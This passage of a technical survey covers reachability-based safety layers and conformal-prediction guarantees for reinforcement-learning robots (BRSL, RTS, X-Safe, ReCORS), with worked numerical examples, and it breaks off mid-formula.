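As in the failsafe check, every accepted plan must end with the robot stopped. The Turtlebot needs six steps to stop, so an eight-step plan leaves two steps before braking must begin. (The pseudocode differs from the safety proof here and adds the braking steps after the eight planned ones.) In normal driving the robot seldom reaches the braking steps, because the next cycle finds a new plan that also ends in a stop.

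After each action, the program stores the result and trains the policy and the ensemble on the stored data. The policy also receives a penalty when it proposes something unsafe.

BRSL computes its reachable sets only from motion recorded offline, before training begins, while the policy and the ensemble learn only from data collected online. An error in the ensemble therefore cannot cause a collision. Suppose the ensemble wrongly predicts that the robot will turn in time to miss a pillar, so the policy's plan leads into the pillar. Without using that prediction, the layer computes where the planned actions could take the robot and finds that this region overlaps the pillar. The error wastes some time and reduces the reward. An error in the offline data is more serious, because nothing else checks the reachable sets.

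*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses the opposite design, in which the safety layer itself depends on a dynamics model learned online. Because this model can be wrong, the layer has to avoid both failures and regions where the model is very uncertain. These regions shrink as the robot collects data, so the layer becomes less conservative, whereas BRSL's reachable sets never improve. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking, the method reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with established baselines, but BRSL aims for no failures at all.

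### A collision check that measures overlap

Take two zonotopes with centers $c_1$ and $c_2$, and put their generators into the columns of matrices $G_1$ and $G_2$. The sets have a point in common if $c_1 + G_1 z_1 = c_2 + G_2 z_2$ for some factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ between −1 and 1. BRSL looks for the smallest limit on the factors that would let the sets meet:

$$v^* = \min_{z_1, z_2, v} v \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_1 z_1 - G_2 z_2 = c_2 - c_1, \quad |z_1| \le v, \quad |z_2| \le v$$

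This is a *linear program*, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. The sets are disjoint exactly when $v^*$ is greater than 1. If an obstacle is a constrained zonotope, the program also includes the zonotope's extra equations.

In one dimension, let both sets have a half-width of 1 meter. With centers at 0 and 3 meters, the condition is $z_1 - z_2 = 3$. The best solution splits this equally, with $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = -1.5$, so $v^* = 1.5$ and the sets are disjoint. With centers at 0 and 1.5 meters, $v^* = 0.75$ and the sets overlap. In general, $v^*$ is the distance between the centers divided by the sum of the half-widths. Scaling both sets by $v^*$ around their centers would make them just touch.

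The value $v^*$ indicates whether the sets overlap, which is enough to reject a plan. It also measures how far they overlap, so the layer can calculate which changes to the actions would reduce the overlap.

### Moving the actions

In the example with centers at 0 and 1.5, moving the robot's set 0.1 meters to the left raises $v^*$ by 0.05. To use this, BRSL has to work out how each action moves the set. Its linear model contains a matrix $M^x$ that multiplies the state and a matrix $M^u$ that multiplies the action. The effect of action $u_h$ on the check at a later step $k$ is

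$$\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial u_h} = \frac{\partial v^*}{\partial \hat c_k}\,(M^x)^{\,k-h-1} M^u$$

where $\hat c_k$ is the center of the reachable set at step $k$. The action first moves the center of the next set, and each later step carries that change forward.

Early actions matter most for a robot with momentum. If the braking robot from the wall example decelerates by an extra 1 m/s² for one 0.1-second step, its position changes by half a centimeter by the end of that step and by 10.5 centimeters one second later. The formula covers all earlier actions, but the pseudocode changes only one action for each overlapping set. The action number in the pseudocode is probably a mistake, because that action comes too late to affect the set.

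BRSL moves each action a small distance in the direction that raises $v^*$ and then projects it back to the allowed inputs:

$$u_h \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_U\left(u_h + \gamma\, \nabla_{u_h} v^*\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{proj}_U$ returns the closest allowed action. For example, the Turtlebot's top speed is 0.25 m/s, so the projection reduces a corrected speed of 0.3 m/s to 0.25 m/s.

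Suppose a robot drives past an obstacle and its action determines its sideways position in meters. The robot's set is centered at 0 and the obstacle at 1.5, each with a half-width of 1. With $\gamma = 0.4$, each update moves the robot 0.2 meters to the left. After three updates, the robot is at −0.6, $v^*$ is 1.05, and the adjustment is finished.

### Where the search fails

If the steering only allows positions between −0.4 and 4, the same search reaches −0.4 after two updates and stops there, with $v^*$ at 0.95, so the sets still overlap. The robot could pass safely on the other side of the obstacle, at 3.6 for example, but moving toward that position would first increase the overlap. The gradient search only takes steps that reduce the overlap, so it never reaches that side.

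Correcting the plan to avoid one obstacle can also push the robot into another. Selim and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted actions may still be unsafe, so BRSL checks all the reachable sets again at the end.

The linear model can also miss useful corrections. Driving forward moves a wheeled robot in whichever direction it faces, so if the recordings cover all headings equally, movements in opposite directions cancel out. The fitted model then contains no effect of speed on position, and the gradient does not show that slowing down would help. Describing the recorded motion relative to the robot's own heading would avoid this.

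Finally, the search may run out of time. In each of these cases, the robot continues its previous plan and eventually brakes. If the search keeps failing after the robot has stopped, the robot stays there, safe but unable to finish the task.

### Searching a small family of trajectories

A plan for BRSL's quadrotor contains 33 numbers, one velocity command for each of three directions at each of 11 steps. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the policy chooses only three numbers for a quadrotor's plan, the components of a peak velocity. The planned velocity follows a fixed type of curve, reaching this peak after 1.5 seconds and returning to zero by 3 seconds, so every plan ends in a stop. A separate controller makes the drone follow the curve.

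RTS uses a known model to compute reachable sets offline for the whole family of trajectories. During operation, it only selects the part of the set that belongs to a particular plan, which is called *slicing*. Suppose the set of possible stopping positions is $2 + \kappa + 0.1\beta$ meters, where $\kappa$ represents the chosen speed, $\beta$ represents tracking errors, and both lie between −1 and 1. The whole set extends from 0.9 to 3.1 meters. For a plan with $\kappa = 0.5$, slicing reduces it to the range from 2.4 to 2.6 meters.

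If the policy's choice is unsafe, RTS samples other parameters and takes the safe one nearest to that choice. If none of the samples is safe, the robot continues its previous plan. Sampling can find a gap on the other side of an obstacle, which the gradient search in the example could not do.

The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes RTS as one of several methods that do most of the computation offline but need a reasonably accurate model. RTS also estimates tracking error from offline samples, so the reachable sets could be too small if the robot's actual error is larger than any in the samples. The small family of plans also excludes some useful maneuvers. For example, a drone limited to one peak velocity per plan cannot swerve left and then right within the same plan.

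Random sampling becomes impractical when there are many parameters. In the steering example, the safe positions between 3.5 and 4 make up about 11% of the allowed range, so ten random samples all miss them about 30% of the time. If a plan required five independent choices like this, only about one random plan in 53,000 would be safe.

Selim and colleagues also criticize RTS for converting zonotopes into lists of faces for its collision checks. With 20 generators, a zonotope can have 380 faces in three dimensions and 31,008 in six. BRSL avoids this conversion because its linear program works directly with the generators.

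### Projection with polynomial zonotopes

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) replaces random sampling with an optimizer that looks for the smallest correction. It computes one reachable set for all allowed actions and tracks which action leads to which part of the set.

They use a *polynomial zonotope*, which preserves this connection for nonlinear motion because, unlike an ordinary zonotope, it can represent products of factors. In one of their examples, a state variable starts at 0 and changes at a rate of $1.7 + u_1 u_2$ for one second. The inputs are $u_1 = -0.5 + 0.5\alpha_1$ and $u_2 = 1 + \alpha_2$, so the final value is

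$$x_2 = 1.2 + 0.5\alpha_1 - 0.5\alpha_2 + 0.5\alpha_1\alpha_2$$

For $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$, this gives the correct value of 1.7, whereas an ordinary zonotope could only give a range from 0.7 to 1.7. Separate factors in the polynomial zonotope represent noise and approximation errors, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe for every value of these factors.

An obstacle with flat faces turns this formula into a set of inequalities for $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The robot avoids the obstacle if it stays beyond at least one of the faces, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 selects which one. The method then solves

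$$\min_\alpha \lVert \alpha - \alpha_a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to these inequalities}$$

where $\alpha_a$ represents the policy's action. In the steering example, the optimizer would see that the left side is out of reach and return a position of about 3.5, the closest safe one.

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the method on a small F1tenth race car, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and on a simulated quadrotor. The race car crashed without the layer but avoided the obstacle and reached its goal when the layer was used. The optimization averaged 0.14 seconds on the car's own computer. In the traffic scenarios, the layer prevented all ten collisions and raised the share of successful runs from 95.35% to 96.25%.

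In the quadrotor test, the robot flew through 100-meter tunnels with random obstacles, using a policy and a task from the RTS study. Both safety layers intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88%). The average correction was about 7% smaller with the optimizer (1.13 m/s) than with RTS (1.22 m/s). The frequency of interventions may be more notable than this difference, because the safety layer had more influence on the flight than the policy did.

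The method needs equations of motion, so it cannot handle black-box dynamics. Recordings can help account for errors in a known model. For the race car, Kochdumper and colleagues recorded real drives and chose noise and measurement errors large enough for the model to cover the recorded drives. The optimization can become very slow in the worst case, and simplifying it makes the layer more conservative. The basic version guarantees safety only up to the end of the planning horizon, unless the plan has to end in a safe stop.

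One criticism of BRSL is that it has to recompute the reachable sets after every correction. The published algorithm does this, but it could probably avoid most of the work by recomputing only the sets' centers. BRSL uses the same linear fit for all plans, so changing an action moves the centers without changing the sets' shapes.

Computation time also creates a safety problem, because the robot keeps moving while the layer calculates. A robot at 2 m/s travels 10 centimeters in 0.05 seconds. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed time for the calculation, predicting where the robot could be at the end of it, and starting the reachable sets from there. BRSL's pseudocode starts them from the current state and doesn't account for the calculation time.

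### Four ways to treat an unsafe action

The simplest correction is replacement, which discards the proposed action and uses a backup such as braking. It needs no search, but the backup can be so different from the proposed action that the robot never finishes its task. BRSL and RTS use replacement when their searches fail.

| Treatment | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change (linear safety layer, polynomial zonotopes) | A formula for the safe actions and an optimizer | Takes too long, or relies on an inaccurate formula |
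| Gradient adjustment (BRSL) | A collision check with a usable gradient | Gets stuck at an input limit or between obstacles |
| Sampling (RTS) | Few plan parameters and a fast check | Misses a small safe region |
| Replacement (braking, backup policies) | A backup that is safe from the current state | Interrupts the task, sometimes permanently |

Gradient adjustment suits black-box dynamics because the linear model that predicts the reachable sets also supplies the gradient, so BRSL needs no further information about the robot. The search could also start from several sampled plans, including some that pass the obstacle on the other side.

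### What corrections do to learning

In an earlier example, the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues changed the action (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5). It would also change (0.8, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) to that same action. All three proposals lead to the same motion and reward, so the learner gets no information about which was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

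One study compared two ways to train a policy with a safety layer that makes the smallest change needed to correct an unsafe action. The first treats the layer as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm stays the same. The second treats the layer as the last part of the policy and calculates how the corrected action changes with the proposed one. Action aliasing, where different proposed actions are corrected to the same safe action, is more harmful in the second method because the corrected action does not change when an unsafe proposal moves straight toward or away from the safe region. Some training runs with the second method failed to converge.

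A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

The penalty, weighted by $w$, favors proposals closer to the safe region. Markgraf and colleagues also developed a version of this remedy for layers inside the policy. With the best remedies, policies that included the layer matched or outperformed those trained with the layer in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train. In a navigation task where the best safe route ran close to obstacles, one of the two learning algorithms did slightly worse with every remedy, including the penalty.

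BRSL also penalizes unsafe proposals, but its pseudocode does not show how. The pseudocode stores the corrected action with the reward. If that reward included the penalty, the learner would associate the penalty with the safe action instead of the unsafe one. Storing the penalty with the proposed action would avoid this.

### Later systems

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) point out that projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe region, so a robot arm often has to work close to a collision. Their safety layer, *X-Safe*, instead shortens actions in proportion, which avoids aliasing. If an arm can normally move up to 1 unit in some direction but only the first 0.6 units are safe, a proposed movement of 1 becomes 0.6 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.3. Different proposals remain different, but the layer also shortens some movements that were already safe.

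X-Safe finds the safe region by testing 1,024 random arm positions at a time in a simulator and cutting away the parts where collisions occur. It repeats this up to 12 times, until the region passes a statistical test. With the published settings, the chance that more than 2% of an accepted region is unsafe is at most 0.5%. If the test fails, the arm moves toward the center of the region instead of stopping. Beaudin and colleagues report that X-Safe loses less than half as much performance as earlier safety layers.

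The method needs the arm's geometry but no equations for its dynamics, because it assumes that the arm reaches each commanded position. This assumption is reasonable for many robot arms in surroundings that change slowly. The method would not be enough for the braking robot, because a collision-free position can still be an inevitable collision state.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) keeps BRSL's reachable sets and gradient adjustment but replaces the learned policy with a large language model. The model, which has no training for the task, receives a text prompt and the robot's current state and returns a plan. The safety layer can stay the same because its check depends only on the planned actions. Hafez and colleagues demonstrated the system in simulations and on real robots.

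To save computation, the algorithm checks a plan only when an obstacle is within a set distance. This distance has to include the robot's stopping distance plus the farthest it could travel before the next check. For the braking robot at 2 m/s, the total is 2.2 meters, as in the failsafe check, or 4 meters if the robot kept driving while the language model took a second to respond.

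## What the no-collision proof assumes, and what can replace it

Selim and colleagues prove that a robot using BRSL never collides, in training or in deployment, if it starts in a safe state and all their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings hold. They use induction, showing that the robot has a safe plan at the start and that a safe plan at one step always leads to one at the next.

At step 0 the robot stands still, and staying there is a safe plan. Suppose it also has a safe plan at some later step $k$. BRSL then searches for a new one. If the search fails, the robot continues the old plan, whose remaining steps have already passed the check. If the search succeeds, the new plan is safe for three reasons:

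1. The computed reachable sets contain every state the robot could actually reach.
2. The collision check finds every overlap between those sets and an obstacle.
3. The plan ends with the robot stopped, and the robot can stay stopped from then on.

In both cases the robot has a safe plan at step $k+1$, and the same argument applies again.

The no-collision proof does not depend on the policy or on the neural networks that predict the next states. The collision check is reliable because it uses a mathematical property of the linear program. The guarantee could still fail if the reachable sets are too small, or if the robot or its surroundings do not behave as the proof requires.

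### What 500 recorded steps can establish

The reachable sets are large enough only if the method has upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the covering radius $\delta$. Selim and colleagues assume that their recordings suffice for this and that both numbers stay the same in operation. (They write that the data give a lower bound on $\delta$, but the proof needs an upper one.)

The estimate of $L$ is the steepest slope between any two recordings. By definition, no slope of the true dynamics is steeper than $L$, so without noise the estimate can equal $L$ but not exceed it. If the estimate is too small, the computed sets may be too small as well.

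Suppose a braking command of 0.90 slows a robot by 0.09 m/s per step. A stronger command locks the wheels, so at 0.92 the robot loses only 0.05 m/s. Between these two commands, the speed loss changes by 2 m/s per unit of command. If the nearest recordings at that speed show a loss of 0.088 m/s at a command of 0.88 and 0.05 m/s at 0.96, the slope between them is only about 0.5.

Noise can also raise the estimate. If two recorded commands differ by 0.01 and noise shifts each outcome by up to 0.01 m/s, noise alone can produce a slope of 2. The higher estimate may happen to make the sets large enough, but it doesn't prove that they are.

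An engineer can avoid the problem by deriving $L$ from physical limits, such as the robot's maximum acceleration, or by multiplying the estimate of $L$ by a safety factor. The guarantee then depends on the engineer's knowledge of the robot as well as on the data. Alanwar and colleagues call finding $L$ and $\delta$ "non-trivial in practice" and refer to other ways of estimating $L$ and to a sampling strategy that achieves a chosen $\delta$.

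Selim and colleagues do not calculate how small $\delta$ can be with 500 recorded steps, but simple geometry gives a lower limit. They assume the robot moves the same way everywhere, so the data only have to cover the velocities and inputs. For a point mass in the plane, these have four dimensions, two for velocity and two for acceleration. A drone with three velocity components and three velocity commands has at least six, and its orientation would add more.

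Scale every velocity and input so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations then fill a cube of volume 1. If every point of the cube is within $\delta$ of a recording, balls of radius $\delta$ around the $N$ recordings cover the whole cube, so their total volume is at least 1:

$$N\, V_d\, \delta^d \ge 1, \qquad V_4 = \frac{\pi^2}{2} \approx 4.93, \qquad V_6 = \frac{\pi^3}{6} \approx 5.17$$

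Here $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. With $N = 500$, the covering radius is at least 0.14 in four dimensions and at least 0.27 in six. The true values must be larger, because balls cannot fill a cube without overlapping. Even a regular four-dimensional grid of 625 points, with five along each dimension, has a covering radius of 0.2.

At ten steps per second, 500 steps are 50 seconds of motion. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.01 would take at least 20 million steps (about 23 days) in four dimensions and about 190 billion steps (some 600 years) in six. Selim and colleagues acknowledge this *curse of dimensionality*, in which the amount of data required grows rapidly with each added dimension.

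With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the extra set $\pm L\delta/2$ in BRSL adds at least 0.07 to the half-width of the reachable set at every step. A constant of about 1 is right for each velocity component of the point mass, because its next value is almost the same as its current one. If each component ranges from −2 to 2 m/s, one scaled unit is 4 m/s, so the uncertainty about the velocity grows by at least 0.28 m/s per step. Full braking at 1 m/s² changes the velocity by only 0.1 m/s per step. BRSL could then never establish that a moving robot will have stopped, so the robot would have to stay at its starting point.

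The robots in the experiments did move, so BRSL must have used much smaller numbers. One likely reason is that it uses a separate covering radius for each dimension. If each radius counts only distances along its own dimension, 500 evenly spread values are 0.002 apart, 70 times less than 0.14. Estimating $\delta$ from nearest neighbors can also give too small a value, because consecutive steps of a continuous drive resemble each other. For example, if the recorded speeds are 0, 0.1, 1.9 and 2.0 m/s, each is 0.1 m/s from its nearest neighbor, but a speed of 1 m/s is 0.9 m/s from the nearest recording.

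Selim and colleagues found that 500 steps were enough in practice, which is compatible with the covering arithmetic. A bound based only on $L$ and $\delta$ must allow for every function with that steepness, including ones that swing up and down between recordings, which a drone's dynamics do not. The real dynamics are smoother, so much smaller sets can contain them. But then the tested robots' safety comes from smoothness that the proof does not use, and the experiments cannot show that the proof's condition was met.

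Later work has kept these assumptions. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) requires Lipschitz dynamics and a known noise bound. The online method of Naderi and colleagues estimates $L$ and $\delta$ from samples in the same way and adds the same halved term, but its recordings become denser as the robot operates.

### Noise, brakes and obstacles

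The proof also needs a bound that the noise never exceeds. For noise without a strict limit, such as Gaussian noise, Selim and colleagues suggest a zonotope that contains it with high probability. This weakens the guarantee, because each step brings new noise that may fall outside the zonotope. If the zonotope contains the noise with probability 0.999 and the robot takes ten steps per second, the noise exceeds the bound about 36 times an hour. Most of these steps would be harmless, but the induction does not hold for them. The noise may also change suddenly, for instance when a drone leaves the shelter of a building. Selim and colleagues point to methods that detect such a change, after which the layer can compute new sets, but the drone has no guarantee between the change and its detection.

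The proof also assumes that a stopped robot stays exactly where it is. This contradicts the equation of motion, which adds noise at every step, including those after the stop. If noise can shift the robot by 1 centimeter per step, the robot can drift up to a meter in 100 steps. For a wheeled robot with locked brakes, an engineer can reasonably set the noise to zero at rest. A drone hovering in wind keeps moving, so it needs a controller that holds it within a known small region, and the layer has to check that whole region against the obstacles.

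The noise also adds some uncertainty about the velocity to every reachable set, so the last set in a plan always contains states in which the robot still moves a little. BRSL's pseudocode requires only that the state at the end of the plan be stopped. The ability to brake within six steps on the Turtlebot, or ten on the quadrotor, is therefore an assumption about the hardware that the recorded data do not confirm.

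The assumption that the robot moves the same way everywhere fails for the warehouse robot, whose wheels slip on the damp patch and grip elsewhere. Recordings from the dry floor do not represent its motion on the patch. The engineer could treat position as another input to the dynamics, but this adds two dimensions to a space that 500 steps already cover poorly. Choosing a noise bound large enough to include the slipping is simpler, but it enlarges the reachable sets across the whole floor.

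Selim and colleagues assume that the robot senses all obstacles perfectly. In their simulation, the Turtlebot's lidar, a laser distance sensor, measures 18 distances across 180 degrees. Neighboring beams are about 10 degrees apart, so a post 30 centimeters wide and 2 meters away could stand between two beams. A real robot would need a sensor with more closely spaced measurements, or a map. For sensors with limited range, Selim and colleagues cite a calculation of the minimum distance at which the robot must detect obstacles. A quadrotor that flies at 7.9 m/s and brakes evenly to a stop in one second travels about 4 meters while braking and another 0.8 meters during a planning step, so it must detect obstacles at least 4.8 meters ahead.

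BRSL also starts each prediction from a single point, which assumes that the robot's state is known exactly. This is easy to change, because the algorithm accepts a set of starting states. A position error of up to 5 centimeters would then widen every reachable set by at least that much.

Moving obstacles are harder. A person who walks at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 meters in the 0.6 seconds the Turtlebot needs to stop. The layer could check each reachable set against all the places the person could reach by that step, and Selim and colleagues mention existing methods of this kind. But a person can walk into a robot that has already stopped, so a failsafe maneuver that ends in a stop no longer rules out every collision.

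Finally, BRSL checks for collisions only at discrete instants. The quadrotor's top speed in the experiments was 7.9 m/s, so at ten steps per second it can travel 0.79 meters between two checks, while the Turtlebot moves at most 2.5 centimeters. One remedy is to enlarge every obstacle by about 0.4 meters, because a robot that travels at most 0.79 meters between checks is always within that distance of one of the two checked positions. This margin also narrows every gap between obstacles by about 0.8 meters. Selim and colleagues leave continuous time to future work but note that similar reachability methods can handle it.

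An engineer can handle violations of most of these assumptions with a margin, a better sensor or a larger set. The covering radius is the exception, because it requires more data than most robots can collect. This is a good reason to consider a weaker guarantee that needs less data.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a model's past errors into a bound on its next error. It does not require a Lipschitz constant, a noise bound or even a good model, but the bound holds only with a chosen probability.

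Suppose a model predicts where a robot will be after one step, and an engineer has measured the prediction error in 1,000 runs that were not used to train the model. The engineer accepts a miss rate of 5%, sorts the 1,000 errors and takes the 951st smallest as the bound. The rank comes from a standard formula:

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1{,}001 \times 0.95 \rceil = 951$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration errors, $\alpha$ is the miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula works because the next run is like the earlier ones, so its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible places in the sorted list. The probability that it is among the lowest 951 is 951/1,001, just over 95%. If the region around the prediction has the 951st smallest calibration error as its radius, it contains the robot's true position at least 95% of the time. A bad model has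 large errors, which make the region larger but still valid.

The runs have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs with the same policy, robot and distribution of starting states meet this condition.

The robot must avoid collisions throughout the run. If the bound for each of ten steps fails 5% of the time, at least one of them could fail in up to half of all runs. The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities (the *union bound*), so the simplest correction is to allow each step to fail only 0.5% of the time, which keeps the total within 5%. The rank becomes $\lceil 1{,}001 \times 0.995 \rceil = 996$, so only four of the 1,000 measured errors lie above the bound.

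How much the bound grows depends on how rare large errors are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, using the 996th smallest error instead of the 951st makes the bound about 43% larger, and rare, very large errors would increase it further. With 50 steps, the bound is the largest of the 1,000 errors. With more than 50, even that error is not enough, and the method gives no finite bound.

A less wasteful correction gives each run a single score, such as its largest error over all steps, and then needs only the 951st smallest score. Errors usually grow during a run, so an unweighted maximum would give the first step as large a bound as the last. Ma and colleagues therefore use a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that multiplies the error at each step by a weight, with the weights chosen to make the bound as tight as possible.

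### ReCORS

Ma and colleagues build conformal prediction into a training method called ReCORS. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. To check a policy from a given starting state, the program applies the policy to the predicted states for $K$ steps and surrounds each prediction with its conformal error bound. If no region touches the unsafe set, the policy counts as verified for that starting state.

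The prediction network is trained to be most accurate on the state components that matter most for safety. Each component gets a weight, which for a single limit of the form $s_j \le b$ is $1/|b| + 1$. In the cartpole task, where a cart balances a pole, the pole may tilt by at most 0.2 radians and the cart may move at most 2.4 meters from the center. Each limit on the angle contributes a factor of 6 and each limit on the position a factor of about 1.4, so the network learns to predict the angle more accurately.

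During training, the policy maximizes the ordinary reward minus a penalty for predicted regions that overlap the unsafe set. Sorting the errors to find their bounds gives no gradient, so a second neural network estimates the bounds then. Training starts with a short horizon $K$, which grows by one step whenever the current policy passes or after a fixed number of rounds.

After training, Ma and colleagues measured errors in 1,000 new runs and checked 2,000 further runs against the resulting bounds. They then calculated a lower limit on the probability that a run stays safe for $K$ steps:

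$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge \left(\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_c)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta_c)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the $N = 2{,}000$ checked runs that passed, $\alpha = 0.1$ is the miss rate of the conformal bounds, and $\delta_c = 0.05$ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. The square root is about 0.03. Even if every checked run passes, the formula gives only $0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 0.83, so the strongest certificate with these settings still allows failure in about one run out of six. A smaller $\alpha$ would raise this limit but also enlarge the regions, so fewer runs would pass.

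The theorem behind this formula assumes the conformal bounds hold with probability 0.9 from every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across starting states. The bounds could hold in 95% of runs from most starting states but only half of the runs from a few difficult ones. A simpler argument works without this assumption, because a run can be unsafe only if its starting state failed the check or its path left the computed regions. If the first happens in at most 3% of runs and the second in at most 10%, at least 87% of runs are safe, or about 83% after the same allowance for an unlucky sample. The result is practically the same, so the gap in the theorem matters little here.

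### Seven tests of ReCORS

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, in seven simulated settings: cartpole, a car following a lane, a drone in two dimensions with simple position limits, the same drone with a minimum distance to obstacles, a drone in three dimensions, and the Safety-Gymnasium tasks HalfCheetah and 72-dimensional CarGoal.

In the cartpole task, no other method's policy had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (1 second), while ReCORS kept a high certified probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). ReCORS also had better certified safety than the other methods in most of the remaining settings.

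The drone results show that such comparisons can be misleading. CRPO and RESPO had certificates about as long as those of ReCORS, but their drones had learned to stay almost in place and earned very little reward, much less than ReCORS. In HalfCheetah, CRPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than ReCORS, but CRPO was the least safe method and PPO-Lagrangian had a much weaker certificate.

ReCORS trained its policies to pass this check and the other methods did not, so its advantage in certified safety comes partly from that training. The number of actual violations is a fairer comparison. Over runs much longer than the certified horizon, ReCORS had very few violations and was either much safer than the other methods or about as safe as the best of them.

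The weighted bound by Cleaveland and colleagues nearly matched the union bound in most settings, and for the two-dimensional drone the union bound was better. Ma and colleagues explain that the errors of their trained systems stayed similar from step to step, so the best weights were almost equal.

ReCORS replaces only part of what BRSL offers. It has no safety layer to correct unsafe actions, either during training or later, so the robot must withstand any failures that its current policy causes while it learns. The certificate also covers only $K$ steps, and by the end of them the robot may already be in an inevitable collision state. A probabilistic check could rule this out by requiring the robot to stop at the end, as BRSL does. Both methods assume that the robot knows its full state, which Ma and colleagues call the most important open problem.

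### When the policy keeps changing

The conformal bound holds only if the calibration runs resemble the deployment runs. A robot that is still learning breaks this condition because each new policy leads it to different states, where the model may be less accurate.

The coasting robot with drag shows how large the effect can be. Its true next speed is $v - 0.1v^2$. Suppose a cautious policy keeps it between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s, and a linear model is tangent to the true curve at 1 m/s. The largest error in the calibration runs is then 0.001 m/s. If the policy learns to drive at 2 m/s, the model's error is 0.1 m/s, a hundred times as large. Every error at that speed exceeds every calibration error, so a bound with a nominal miss rate of 5% fails every time.

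ReCORS deals with this by collecting new runs with the latest policy in every round of training and updating the prediction network on them. The bounds used during training are still estimates, because each update changes the policy after the runs are collected. For the final certificate, the policy has to stay fixed while the engineer collects fresh calibration and verification runs. The premise is then sound for that policy on the same robot. The certificate no longer applies if the robot keeps learning after deployment, carries a heavier load or starts from different places.

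Another remedy is to choose an error that depends less on the policy. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for reachable sets. Its method needs neither a noise bound nor a Lipschitz constant. Alanwar, who introduced the set computation in BRSL, is a co-author.

It fits one linear model by least squares and uses zonotopes to predict every state the model can reach from the permitted starting states with the permitted inputs. For each calibration run, it then uses the model to predict the path from the actual starting state and inputs, and measures how far the true path departs from that prediction at each step. It divides each departure by the typical departure at that step and takes the largest result as the run's score. The calibrated score determines how much to enlarge the predicted sets.

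For a linear system, part of the departure comes from noise and the rest from errors in the model. Only the part from model errors depends on the controller and the starting states. If the model is accurate, that part is small, so a bound obtained from cautious driving remains nearly valid for a bolder policy. In experiments on a five-dimensional linear system and a two-dimensional nonlinear one, the sets contained more than 99% of runs on average after the controller and starting states changed, whereas sets calibrated directly on the observed states lost coverage. For nonlinear systems, the method uses several local linear models, and the coasting robot example shows why their errors can still depend strongly on the policy.

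Huang and colleagues also correct a weakness in the standard formula. Its 95% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so the bound from any one set can fail more than 5% of the time. With 100 calibration runs, the chance of this is 43.6%. Huang and colleagues use a slightly larger bound that meets the 5% limit with a stated confidence, which is called a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. With 1,000 runs, taking the 962nd smallest score instead of the 951st gives 95% confidence that the bound fails at most 5% of the time.

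The smallest possible number of calibration runs for a miss rate $\alpha$ and a confidence of $1-\delta_c$ is

$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta_c}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

A 5% miss rate with 95% confidence takes 59 runs, with the largest score as the bound. That bound is too small only if all 59 scores fall among the lowest 95% of possible scores, which has a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. Unlike the covering radius, the number of runs doesn't depend on their length or on the number of dimensions. The 500 steps that Selim and colleagues recorded would make 62 runs of eight steps, the length of a Turtlebot plan. However, pieces of a continuous drive are not independent, and the model needs separate training data.

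A miss rate of 5% is too high for BRSL, however, because the robot makes a new plan ten times per second. In a one-minute episode it makes 600 plans, and about 30 of them could leave their predicted sets. To keep the chance of any miss in the episode below 1%, a union bound allows a miss rate of one in 60,000 per plan, which requires about 180,000 calibration runs. That many runs are feasible in a simulator but hard on a physical robot. The calculation is also pessimistic about collisions, since a miss leads to one only if an obstacle is in the way. Even with that much data, the calibration runs may not start from states like those the robot plans from, because those states depend on the policy and on earlier corrections.

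### Safe sets with a failure probability

A probabilistic guarantee can also apply to a region where the robot is supposed to stay. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) compute a set of states from which some policy can keep the robot in the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. This set is a probabilistic, finite-time version of the maximal safe set. The guarantee holds for whatever policy the robot learns, as long as a safety layer permits only actions that keep the robot in the set.

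The calculation runs backward from the last step. At step $N$, the probability of having stayed safe is 1 inside the candidate set $\Omega$ and 0 outside. For each earlier step $j$, the program estimates the probability of staying in the set under the best action:

$$\tilde p_j(x) = \max_u \left[\hat\theta_j^\top \phi(x,u) - \beta_j\, \sigma_j(x,u)\right] \quad \text{for } x \in \Omega$$

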